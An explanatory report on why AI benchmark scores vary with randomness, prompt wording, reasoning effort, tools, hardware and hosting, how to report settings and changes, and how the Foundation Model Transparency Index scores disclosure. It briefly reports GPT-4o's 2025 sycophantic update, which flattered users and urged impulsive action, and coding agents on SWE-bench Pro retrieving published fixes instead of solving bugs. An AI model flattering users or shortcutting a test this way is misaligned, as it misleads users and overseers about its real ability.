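Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues published the largest set of repeated tests on reasoning, *ReasonBENCH*, in December 2025 and later extended it to newer models. They tested 12 models and, separately, ten ways of prompting one small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The prompting methods ranged from asking for the answer directly to searching through many partial solutions. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnets, and the researchers generally ran each configuration 30 times.

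On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best prompting method beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs. Someone who tried each method once would have had nearly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win. On the same questions, the best model beat the second best in 88% of paired runs.

Potamitis and colleagues also reran three of the prompting methods at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The spread of scores at zero was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. The researchers did not establish why. Batching is one possible cause, but some prompting methods also make their own random choices, which remain even at a temperature of zero.

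Agents work through a task in many steps using tools, so they have more chances to make errors. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to repair real software faults, using three models and two kinds of agent software. The score of a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. An improvement of two or three points could therefore be due to chance.

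A stable score can also hide a lot of variation in individual answers. Suppose each of the software firm's 500 test contracts contains one liability cap, and the assistant finds each cap with a probability of 90%, independently on every run. The score will nearly always fall between 87% and 93%, but two runs will give different results for 90 contracts on average (500 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In practice the number would be lower, because the assistant would find some caps every time and miss others every time. The reviewers work on one contract at a time, so variation in each answer matters more to them than variation in the score.

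They could run the assistant twice and read every clause it marked on either run. Under the same assumptions, this would cut the misses from 10% to 1%, at double the cost and with more false alarms. A second run wouldn't help with a cap the assistant misses every time.

### Wording, layout and hidden instructions

A model calculates its scores from the exact tokens in the prompt, so an extra line break or a different label makes a new input, even if a person would hardly notice the change. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested open models on prompts that contained worked examples, changing only formatting such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The largest accuracy gap they found between formats was 76 percentage points, though typical gaps were smaller. It occurred in a Llama 2 model that is now mostly of historical interest.

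Later experiments still show systematic shifts. Potamitis and colleagues rewrote prompts that had left the answer format unclear and also repaired the programs that read the answers. All ten prompting methods then scored higher with GPT-4.1 nano. The simplest one, which asks for an answer straight away, rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread between runs stayed about the same. Because they made both changes together, part of the gain may have come from correct answers that the old programs had missed. Either way, a score that appears to describe only the model partly reflects the test's formatting.

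Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always help. In the logic tests by Poddar and colleagues, average accuracy was 82.7% with no examples and 79.1% with four. Of 6,720 cases, the models got 786 right only without examples and 546 right only with them. The outcome therefore differed in about a fifth of the cases, though some of these would probably have changed on a simple rerun.

The wording of a scoring instruction also affects results. Many developers use one model to grade another's answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the grading scale in such a test. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 79% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. The model appears biased toward round numbers, wherever the scale ends.

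Few people would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but the remedy Kim and colleagues tested is more widely relevant. They added an instruction to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. The share of mathematics answers whose converted score differed by more than ten points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale then fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For answers to open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, so the effect of an instruction evidently depends on the task.

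Deployers often put instructions of this kind in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's text and users normally don't see. The software firm might write, "Mark a clause only if you are confident that it departs from the standard terms." The assistant would then probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more nonstandard clauses. The firm intends this trade-off, but the reviewers can't read the instruction and might assume that an unmarked clause is safe.

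### Reasoning effort and length limits

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The effort setting influences how much they write, which affects how long the user waits and how much the deployer pays. A length limit caps the number of tokens, usually including those used for reasoning, so a model can reach the limit before it answers. The test will then record a failure that has little to do with the model's ability.

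Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, tried both settings on 340 new problems in advanced mathematics. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct. For the open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B, the results were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Length limit in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16,384 | 18.5% |
| High | 16,384 | 26.5% |
| High | 81,920 | 29.7% |

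The same model solved 63 problems in one configuration and 101 in another. Qwen3-235B has no effort setting, but increasing its length limit alone raised its score from 15.0% to 22.4%. A buyer who compared Qwen3's score at the higher limit with GPT-OSS-120B's score at medium effort would rank the two models in the wrong order.

More computing didn't bring the same steady improvement on another 99 problems that had no valid answer, for example because an assumption was missing. The correct response to these problems was to point out the flaw. Contracts sometimes have a similar gap, such as a reference to an annex that nobody attached. Paying for more reasoning might help the contract team's assistant with a complicated indemnity clause without making it any more likely to notice that the annex is missing.

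Potamitis and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they varied the effort setting of GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs for each setting. Token use rose steadily with effort, but the differences in quality were no larger than the variation between runs. The two findings are compatible, because long chains of reasoning help with research mathematics but may not help with a mixture of tasks that includes writing sonnets, and small gains are hard to detect in ten runs. More effort can also make results worse. Claude Fable 5, for example, did better at "high" than at "max" on the vending-machine benchmark. The software firm can't tell from these results which effort level suits contracts, so it has to measure the error rate and cost at each level itself.

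### Tools, agent software and computing resources

A tool can raise a score by making the task easier than the one people care about. The coding company Cursor examined agents' attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, and found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' later history and restricted the internet connection, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

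These shifts are systematic. The lower figures are the better guide for anyone with a new fault, because no one has published a repair for it yet. The contract assistant could have the same problem. If the archive its search tool uses contains copies of the 500 test contracts with the lawyers' marks, the assistant can look up the answers. The software firm would have to remove those copies before the test.

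An agent's results also depend on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Scores differed by six percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Anthropic notes that the leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few percentage points apart.

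ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises Anthropic's comparison of six setups. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes that weren't the agent's fault. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. An agent might, for instance, load a large file into memory all at once, which works only on a big machine. So a test on a small machine partly measures how efficiently an agent uses resources, while a test on a big one partly measures what it can do by brute force. Both are reasonable to measure, but they can favour different models.

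The benchmark's developers have since started working on the problem. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato with devising a method for calibrating resources and running the experiments for it.

Infrastructure difficulties sometimes prevent a full test. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, they led OpenAI to evaluate its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that scored 70% on those 477 would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

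Agent software passes commands between the model and the machine and controls what information the model receives. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software because the software can affect performance. It also notes that some of these programs set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways users can't see or correct. In that case, even a conscientious deployer couldn't state the full configuration.

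Changing the agent software doesn't always change a model's score much. A Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduces lists three entries that ran GPT-5.5 with different agent software and scored 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2%. Each score has a margin of error of a little over two points, so the gap between the highest and the lowest could be chance. But these entries are all from the top ten, where agent software that got poor results from GPT-5.5 wouldn't appear, so the list probably understates how much the choice of software matters.

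### Hosting providers and numerical precision

Anyone can offer an open-weights model as a service, so several companies may host the same one. They can run it on different hardware, with different default settings, length limits and numerical precision. A customer who switches to a cheaper host may change several settings at once, possibly without knowing which.

Quantisation, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Unlike the rounding that varies with the batch, quantisation changes the weights themselves, in the same way for every request. It can therefore shift results systematically, and repeating the test won't average the shift away. Hosts deliberately trade quality for lower costs in this way, but their customers may not know.

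The prompt's format can also go wrong at this stage. Before a conversation reaches a model, the serving software adds markers that separate the instructions, the user's words and the model's replies. Each family of models uses its own markers. Soni had to exclude a small DeepSeek model from the results of *ToolFailBench* because a mismatch in this software made the output invalid. A Mistral model appeared never to call a tool, and Soni suspects the program for recognising tool calls was partly responsible. Someone who saw only a score of zero might have concluded that the model couldn't use tools.

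Researchers don't always control which host they use. Poddar and colleagues reached most of their 14 models through a service that automatically chose the cheapest host. This was a sensible way to save money and is close to what many customers do, but their results may combine the effects of the models with those of the hosts. A host could also serve a different model from the one it names, and a customer would need separate tests to detect this.

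### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Stronger models do seem to be less sensitive to wording, with exceptions. Kim and colleagues had 17 models grade the same answers to science and mathematics questions on a scale from 0 to 5 and on one from 0.74 to 1.48. They then converted both scores to a scale of 100 and counted how often the two differed by more than ten points. These are eight of the models:

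| Grading model | Answers with a difference above ten points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% |

The older Llama models were extremely sensitive to settings, and the newest models from OpenAI and Qwen were much less so. But the models differ in more than age. GPT-5.4 is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the improvement between those two, which are a fairer comparison, was slight. Size doesn't fully explain the differences either, because among the Qwen3 models the smallest was the least sensitive.

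Poddar and colleagues measured consistency by giving each model four versions of the same logic problem: the original, one with nonsense words in place of the nouns, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the 14 models, consistency rose with accuracy, partly because a model that gets 99.6% of the answers right, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, can hardly be inconsistent. Its score therefore doesn't show that it would be as consistent on harder problems.

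Random variation shows a similar trend. In three pairs of small OpenAI models, Potamitis and colleagues found that the larger "mini" version varied less between runs than the "nano" version. By their measure, variance between runs was also lower in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5, by 18% for mini and 32% for nano. But GPT-5.4 nano also had a lower average score than GPT-5 nano, so lower variance doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

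All three studies used short tasks with a single answer or score. But developers now sell their strongest models largely as agents that work for hours, and the evidence on agents suggests that stronger models are still sensitive to settings. Opus 4.8 Max, a leading model in 2026, scored 14 points lower when Cursor restricted its access to information. A more capable agent can make more use of resources such as a bigger machine or a published answer, so its results may depend on them more than a weaker agent's would.

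For the contract assistant, this suggests the software firm can worry less about commas and line breaks in its instructions than it would have in 2023, and should pay more attention to the search tool, the length limit and the effort setting. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the firm will have to run its 500 contracts again if it moves the assistant to either model.

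## How to report settings and later changes to them

Suppose the software firm says only that its contract assistant "scored 82% in our tests". A buyer can't repeat the test without knowing the model version and the settings, and can't tell whether 82% was the only result or the best of twenty. The figure may also be out of date, because either the firm or the AI company can change the system after the test.

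### What a usable report contains

A usable report gives the exact model version, every setting (including those left at their defaults), the number of runs, the spread of scores across reasonable alternatives, and the setting that changes the result most. For the contract assistant, all this fits in a short table. The entries are invented:

| Item | The software firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company's full version name, the host, and the dates of the test |
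| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, a limit of 8,000 tokens, search tool on, version 14 of the system prompt; temperature not set, so the AI company's default applied |
| Runs | Three runs of this configuration, which scored 81%, 82% and 83% |
| Spread | 74% to 85% across five wordings of the instructions |
| Most influential setting | The wording of the instructions; changing the reasoning effort moved the score by two points at most |

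Default settings belong in the table because the AI company controls them. If the firm never sets the temperature, for example, that company chooses it and may change it next month.

The report should also explain how the firm combined its runs. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark SOOHAK, GPT-5 solved 26.4% on average over three attempts and 40.9% at least once. Son and colleagues publish both figures. They also say in a footnote that they ran GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in identical configurations and reported GPT-5 because it did best. Readers need to know this because the best of several results is partly due to luck.

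### An invented example with 500 clauses

Say the firm tests the assistant on 500 clauses and it classifies 410 correctly, or 82%. A different set of 500 clauses from similar contracts would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The true rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, so the firm could publish an error bar from roughly 79% to 85%.

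The firm then writes four other versions of its instructions that a lawyer would consider equivalent, and runs the same 500 clauses with each. The five versions score 74%, 78%, 82%, 83% and 85%. Five scores on five separate sets of clauses would typically span about four points from chance alone. These span 11 points, and the lowest is well outside the error bar.

The spread across the five wordings matters more to the reviewers than the standard error, because they face 75 mistakes in 500 clauses at 85% accuracy and 130 at 74%. Testing on 2,000 clauses would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, but the five wordings would probably still score between about 74% and 85%.

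Even if customers use only the wording the firm ships, the other four scores become relevant once somebody edits the instructions or replaces the model, and both happen often in a product of this kind. If the scores vary widely, even a small edit calls for a new test. The firm may choose the wording that scored 85%, but it should then test that wording on fresh clauses, because the best of five will usually score a little lower the second time.

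### What error bars include and leave out

Many developers publish benchmark scores without error bars. Miller (2024) wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to teach researchers the standard statistics for such scores. The paper's example compares two models, called Galleon and Dreadnought, on tests of mathematics, coding and multilingual mathematics. In such a comparison, researchers need to know whether the gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce.

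If both configurations answered the same questions, it helps to compare their answers one by one. Suppose a new version of the assistant scores 84% on the 500 clauses, up from 82%. If *b* clauses went from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of clauses. With 30 improvements and 20 new mistakes, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the two-point gain could easily be luck. With 12 improvements and two new mistakes, it is 0.7 points, and the same gain is fairly convincing. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of clauses would give a standard error of 2.4 points in both cases. The firm should therefore publish how many answers changed in each direction as well as the two totals.

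The simple formula assumes that the clauses are independent, and often they aren't. If the 500 clauses come from 50 contracts, ten from each, one badly scanned contract can cause ten wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.2 between mistakes in the same contract, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.9 points (1.7 × √(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

Even a correct error bar covers only the chance variation from which clauses ended up in the test and from the model's random choices. It leaves out the 11 points that depend on wording, mistakes in the lawyers' marking, and the difference between the American filings in the test and the German contracts a customer may upload. Readers tend to take a narrow error bar to mean that a score is dependable in general, so the firm should print the spread across wordings next to the error bar.

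### The NIST drafts

The current US guidance on this kind of test is a draft, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three sections: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, though NIST also invited comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

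NIST's stated aims for evaluations are validity, transparency and reproducibility. Reproducibility alone requires reporting most of the items in the table above, since nobody can repeat a test without knowing the version and the settings. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance on automated evaluations. It does not cover how to interpret results. For tests of agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents on agent reliability, the design of the agent software and the configuration of the isolated machine where the agent works.

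A companion report from February 2026, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that can separate several sources of variation. In many cases this measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. According to NIST, it also estimates each question's difficulty and breaks down the total variation. The software firm could use this kind of regression to find out how much of the variation in its scores comes from the clauses, from rerunning the test and, if it had tested several wordings, from the wording.

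### How published studies report their settings

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) provide one good example in *M-GATE*, which tests models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. They treat a model and its reasoning setting as one configuration, and publish results for 82 configurations of 53 models. For each configuration, they list the exact version name and the service they used to access it. They print their prompts, send no generation settings besides the reasoning setting, and count requests that failed after every retry as wrong answers.

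Burkert and colleagues run the grammar test once at temperature zero and three times at each model's default temperature, and report the average and the worst of the three. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, so they mark those models' scores with an asterisk in the temperature-zero results. They also tell readers not to rank models whose grammar scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, differ by less than 0.05. However, each task has a single fixed prompt, so readers can't tell how much the ranking depends on the prompt's wording.

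Reporting every effort level can change a buyer's decision. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, gave models 1,440 problems about arguments that new information can defeat, and kept the prompt and scoring versions the same throughout:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.5% | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.6% | 34.5% | 33.2% |

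Effort clearly affects the performance of both models, but a customer of the older one would gain nothing by paying for the highest level. Reporting a single score per model would have hidden this. The ranking of effort levels also depends on the task. In *M-GATE*, reasoning reliably improved translation but made some models worse at detecting grammatical errors.

The host is harder to report. Poddar and colleagues disclosed that a service had picked the cheapest host for most of their models, so readers at least know about the problem. However, the cheapest host can change whenever prices do, so this disclosure doesn't identify the company that ran each model. Their method section lists reproducibility among the criteria for choosing models, but repeating the experiment would require knowing which host gave each answer and at what numerical precision.

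Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, reached their models through a similar service and describe in detail what they could not find out. They requested a temperature of 0.5, but the service doesn't report the temperature it applied, and three of the models probably allow only their default. In a table of settings, "unknown" is a proper entry for such a value and more useful than the requested one. Over time, the service may also send requests for the same model name to different hosts or to versions with different precision. They therefore give the dates of data collection, reproduce every prompt word for word, include a completed reporting checklist, and say they can't guarantee that anyone will get the same answers. The provider withdrew one of their ten models before the main experiment, so they had to rely on older data for it.

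### GPT-4o in April 2025

A complete report describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that nobody had altered the temperature. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted his reply, which included the sentence "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." Three later incidents have shown how a system can still change. In the first, the company replaced the model and kept the name.

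OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* recounts that users noticed it agreeing with them even when an assistant should push back. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that by the next day the rollback was complete for free users and was being completed for paying users.

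OpenAI first said it had given too much weight in training to immediate reactions such as a thumbs-up. In a second account, on 2 May, it described how it builds and tests updates. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was much happier with this account than with the first, which he had criticised as "relatively thin". So users got a reasonably full explanation one week after the change, and four days after OpenAI had started to reverse it.

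Willison also notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates. "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" could therefore mean any of several models, so a test result under that name is hard to interpret without a date. Outsiders had also spotted a change in ChatGPT's system prompt that may have contributed to the flattery. With an official record of both changes, they could have discussed the cause without first having to work out what had changed.

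### Anthropic's hosting faults in 2025

In the second incident, three separate hosting bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers from August to early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ reports that Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, which made the service harder to manage.

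Users complained first, and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Its incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), thanks the community for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. The log also shows what the company disclosed and when:

- On 9 September it gave dates for two bugs that it had already fixed. One had affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more severely from 29 August. The other had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September.
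- On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list and said it had found the root causes.
- On 17 September it published a technical postmortem.

The first of these entries refers to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem put the share at 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Both can be right, since the first figure covers the whole period and the second only its peak, but customers working during that hour would have wanted the 16% figure sooner.

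A fault that affects a minority of requests is easy to miss in an average. If accuracy fell by ten points on 16% of requests, the overall score would fall by only 1.6 points, less than one standard error on the software firm's benchmark. The affected users would see a much larger drop, which may be partly why they noticed before the company did.

In a passage quoted in Willison's post on the postmortem, Anthropic also stated that it never lowers model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That promise concerns the model, but half a year later many users of Claude Code got weaker answers after the company changed a default in the product.

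### Claude Code in 2026

The third incident combined a changed default, a bug and a new instruction. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces complaints about its coding product to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
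| Bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was only slightly worse and much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and later added startup notices and an effort selector. Most users stayed on medium anyway, while complaining that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic disclosed the change promptly, but the default had more influence than the disclosure on which setting people used.

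The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it on every later turn of the session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

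The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

Because the three changes began on different dates and affected different users, they looked like a vague general decline. Users again supplied the evidence. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims but that the symptoms match closely.

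Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. The postmortem is unusually specific and even includes the wording of the instruction, but it came seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic couldn't have disclosed the bug before finding it, but it could have announced the new instruction on the day it shipped.

Unlike the 2026 changes, the 2025 bugs affected Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies use its models. A firm could therefore have pinned its model version and every setting in 2025 and still received worse answers. A software firm that used the API and set the effort level itself would not have noticed the 2026 changes.

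### System prompts and change logs

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. Anyone can compare two versions of a published prompt to see what the company changed. If Claude Code's users had seen the new length limits on 16 April, they could at least have suspected those limits.

They still would not have known the effect, and neither did Anthropic after weeks of tests. A published prompt is most useful with scores from before and after each edit. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, and remove individual lines to test their effect. It did not promise in the postmortem to publish the scores.

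Companies have reason to keep instructions private if they would help attackers get around a filter or if a competitor would copy the wording. The software firm could still meet most of its customers' needs by publishing the substance of its instructions, for instance that the assistant marks a clause only when it is confident.

A change log extends the same idea to the whole configuration. A useful entry gives the date, the old and new values, the measured effect and a way to go back, as in this invented one:

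> 3 November: We changed the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Accuracy on our 500 test clauses fell from 84% to 82%, and the average waiting time fell by half. You can restore high effort under Preferences.

With an entry like "various improvements", the contract team couldn't connect a rise in missed clauses with anything the firm did. An entry for a new model should include a new version name, and the old version should remain available for a while so that customers can compare the two and adjust their habits.

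A log can't include faults that nobody has noticed, so the software firm should also rerun its benchmark regularly. Small declines are hard to detect this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 79%, the firm would need about 2,700 clauses in each test if it used different clauses every time. It would need fewer if it reused the same clauses and compared the answers one by one. Complaints from reviewers also help, provided the firm records the version, settings and time of each answer and can look them up later.

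### Cheaper ways to test many settings

Developers can object that nobody can afford to test every setting. Five wordings, three temperatures, three effort levels and two hosts make 90 configurations, and ten runs of each on 500 clauses would take 450,000 requests. The cost may still be bearable for short tasks. Poddar and colleagues tested 168 configurations on 160 logic problems for about $500. The objection is much stronger for agents that work for hours on each task.

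The firm can write a useful report without testing all 90 configurations. It could test the one it ships and others that each change one setting, ten in total. Running each three times would take 15,000 requests, a thirtieth of the full number. This would identify the most influential setting but miss harmful combinations, such as high effort with a tight length limit. To look for these, the firm could pick 20 of the 90 at random and run each once, which would give it about a 91% chance of including at least one of the nine worst.

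Burkert and colleagues used a small test to justify not running their translation task three more times at the default temperature, which would have roughly quadrupled its cost. The small test compared temperature zero with the default for five models in six languages, using an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test may find no difference because it has too little data. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small, because the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within a chosen margin, here five points on a 100-point scale.

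Four of the five models passed on each task. Qwen 3.6 Max failed on translation, where it scored 4.0 points lower at its default temperature, with an interval from 2.9 to 5.2. Grok 4.3 passed with a drop of 3.3 points, because its interval ended at 4.6. The two models were not very different, so "equivalent" meant close enough for this purpose. The software firm would have to decide for itself whether 25 more mistakes in 500 clauses are close enough.

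Another way to reduce the number of runs is to stop early when the answers agree. At temperatures above zero, Poddar and colleagues asked each question up to ten times but stopped if the first five answers were the same. This works well for easy questions, but it can make a model look more certain than it is. For example, if the assistant marks a clause in 67% of runs, the first five runs will all agree about 14% of the time.

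A developer can also use existing data to decide how many runs to do. Marks and Vollberg repeatedly drew smaller samples from an earlier experiment with 60 simulated participants per model. They found that 30 would give almost the same precision, so they halved the number.

For repeated checks after release, a shorter test of difficult items is often enough. Burkert and colleagues use the 50 hardest of their 100 sentences for their main translation scores. This halves the length of a run and widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores of four strong models from 0.18 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The software firm could similarly keep 100 difficult clauses for a weekly check. It shouldn't publish the result as the assistant's error rate, which would look far too high, and it should run all 500 clauses if a weekly score is worrying.

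## Scoring disclosures for completeness and clarity

Suppose the manufacturer is comparing the contract assistant with a rival product, and both suppliers call themselves transparent. The contract team could write ten questions, such as "Does the supplier publish its error rate on scanned contracts?", and count how many each supplier answers. Each question would need a written rule for what counts as an answer. If the rule requires an error rate and the number of contracts tested, the answer "highly accurate on scans" fails no matter who grades it. Researchers compare AI developers in much the same way.

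### How the Transparency Index works

The best-known scoring project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can build other products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The work took a year and had four stages.

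The team first wrote the indicators, and outside researchers then reviewed them. Thirty-four cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. Each has a definition, notes on what satisfies it, and a sample answer.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the reports from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search. On average, it found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. People still had to check everything the agent found, because some of it looked relevant but wasn't.

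In the third stage, two team members graded every answer independently, with one point for a pass and none for a fail. They disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases and settled those by discussion. Finally, the companies saw their grades and could respond. On average they clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points.

The final scores averaged 41 out of 100. In the table, data acquisition has 12 indicators on where the data came from, and data properties has five on facts such as size and languages. The last column averages each company's percentages on 15 large topics, including those two.

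| Company | Score | Data acquisition | Data properties | Average of 15 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 69% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 64% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 52% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 37% |
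| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 29% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Training data is among the weakest areas of disclosure. Companies passed 31% of the indicators on data acquisition and 15% of those on data properties, the lowest figure for any topic. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so researchers can't use the disclosures to check whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data.

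The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But one company that refused to take part had argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that serve businesses.

### A pass and a fail

One data indicator is the question "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" To earn the point, a developer has to state which methods it uses: public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, data that people create or annotate, data that models generate, or something else. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, from the research centre that runs the Index, reproduces a passing answer, in which IBM listed public datasets, crawling, licensing and synthetic data. An answer such as "We train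 on a diverse mix of sources" would fail because it names no method.

IBM's answer is short and contains no names or amounts. Other indicators cover those, such as the ones on the five largest public datasets and the five largest sources of licensed data. The Index team used to ask about every source, but narrowed the question after finding that companies disclosed nothing on some topics.

A longer answer can fail if it answers a different question. One question in the 2024 edition was about the copyright status of all the training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the company's report for that edition, IBM replied that its technical report clearly described its copyright filtering, and it received no point. A novelist who reads a description of the filter still can't tell whether the remaining data include copyrighted books.

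### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Over this period, the Index changed its questions, the companies it scored and how it collected answers, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open companies were.

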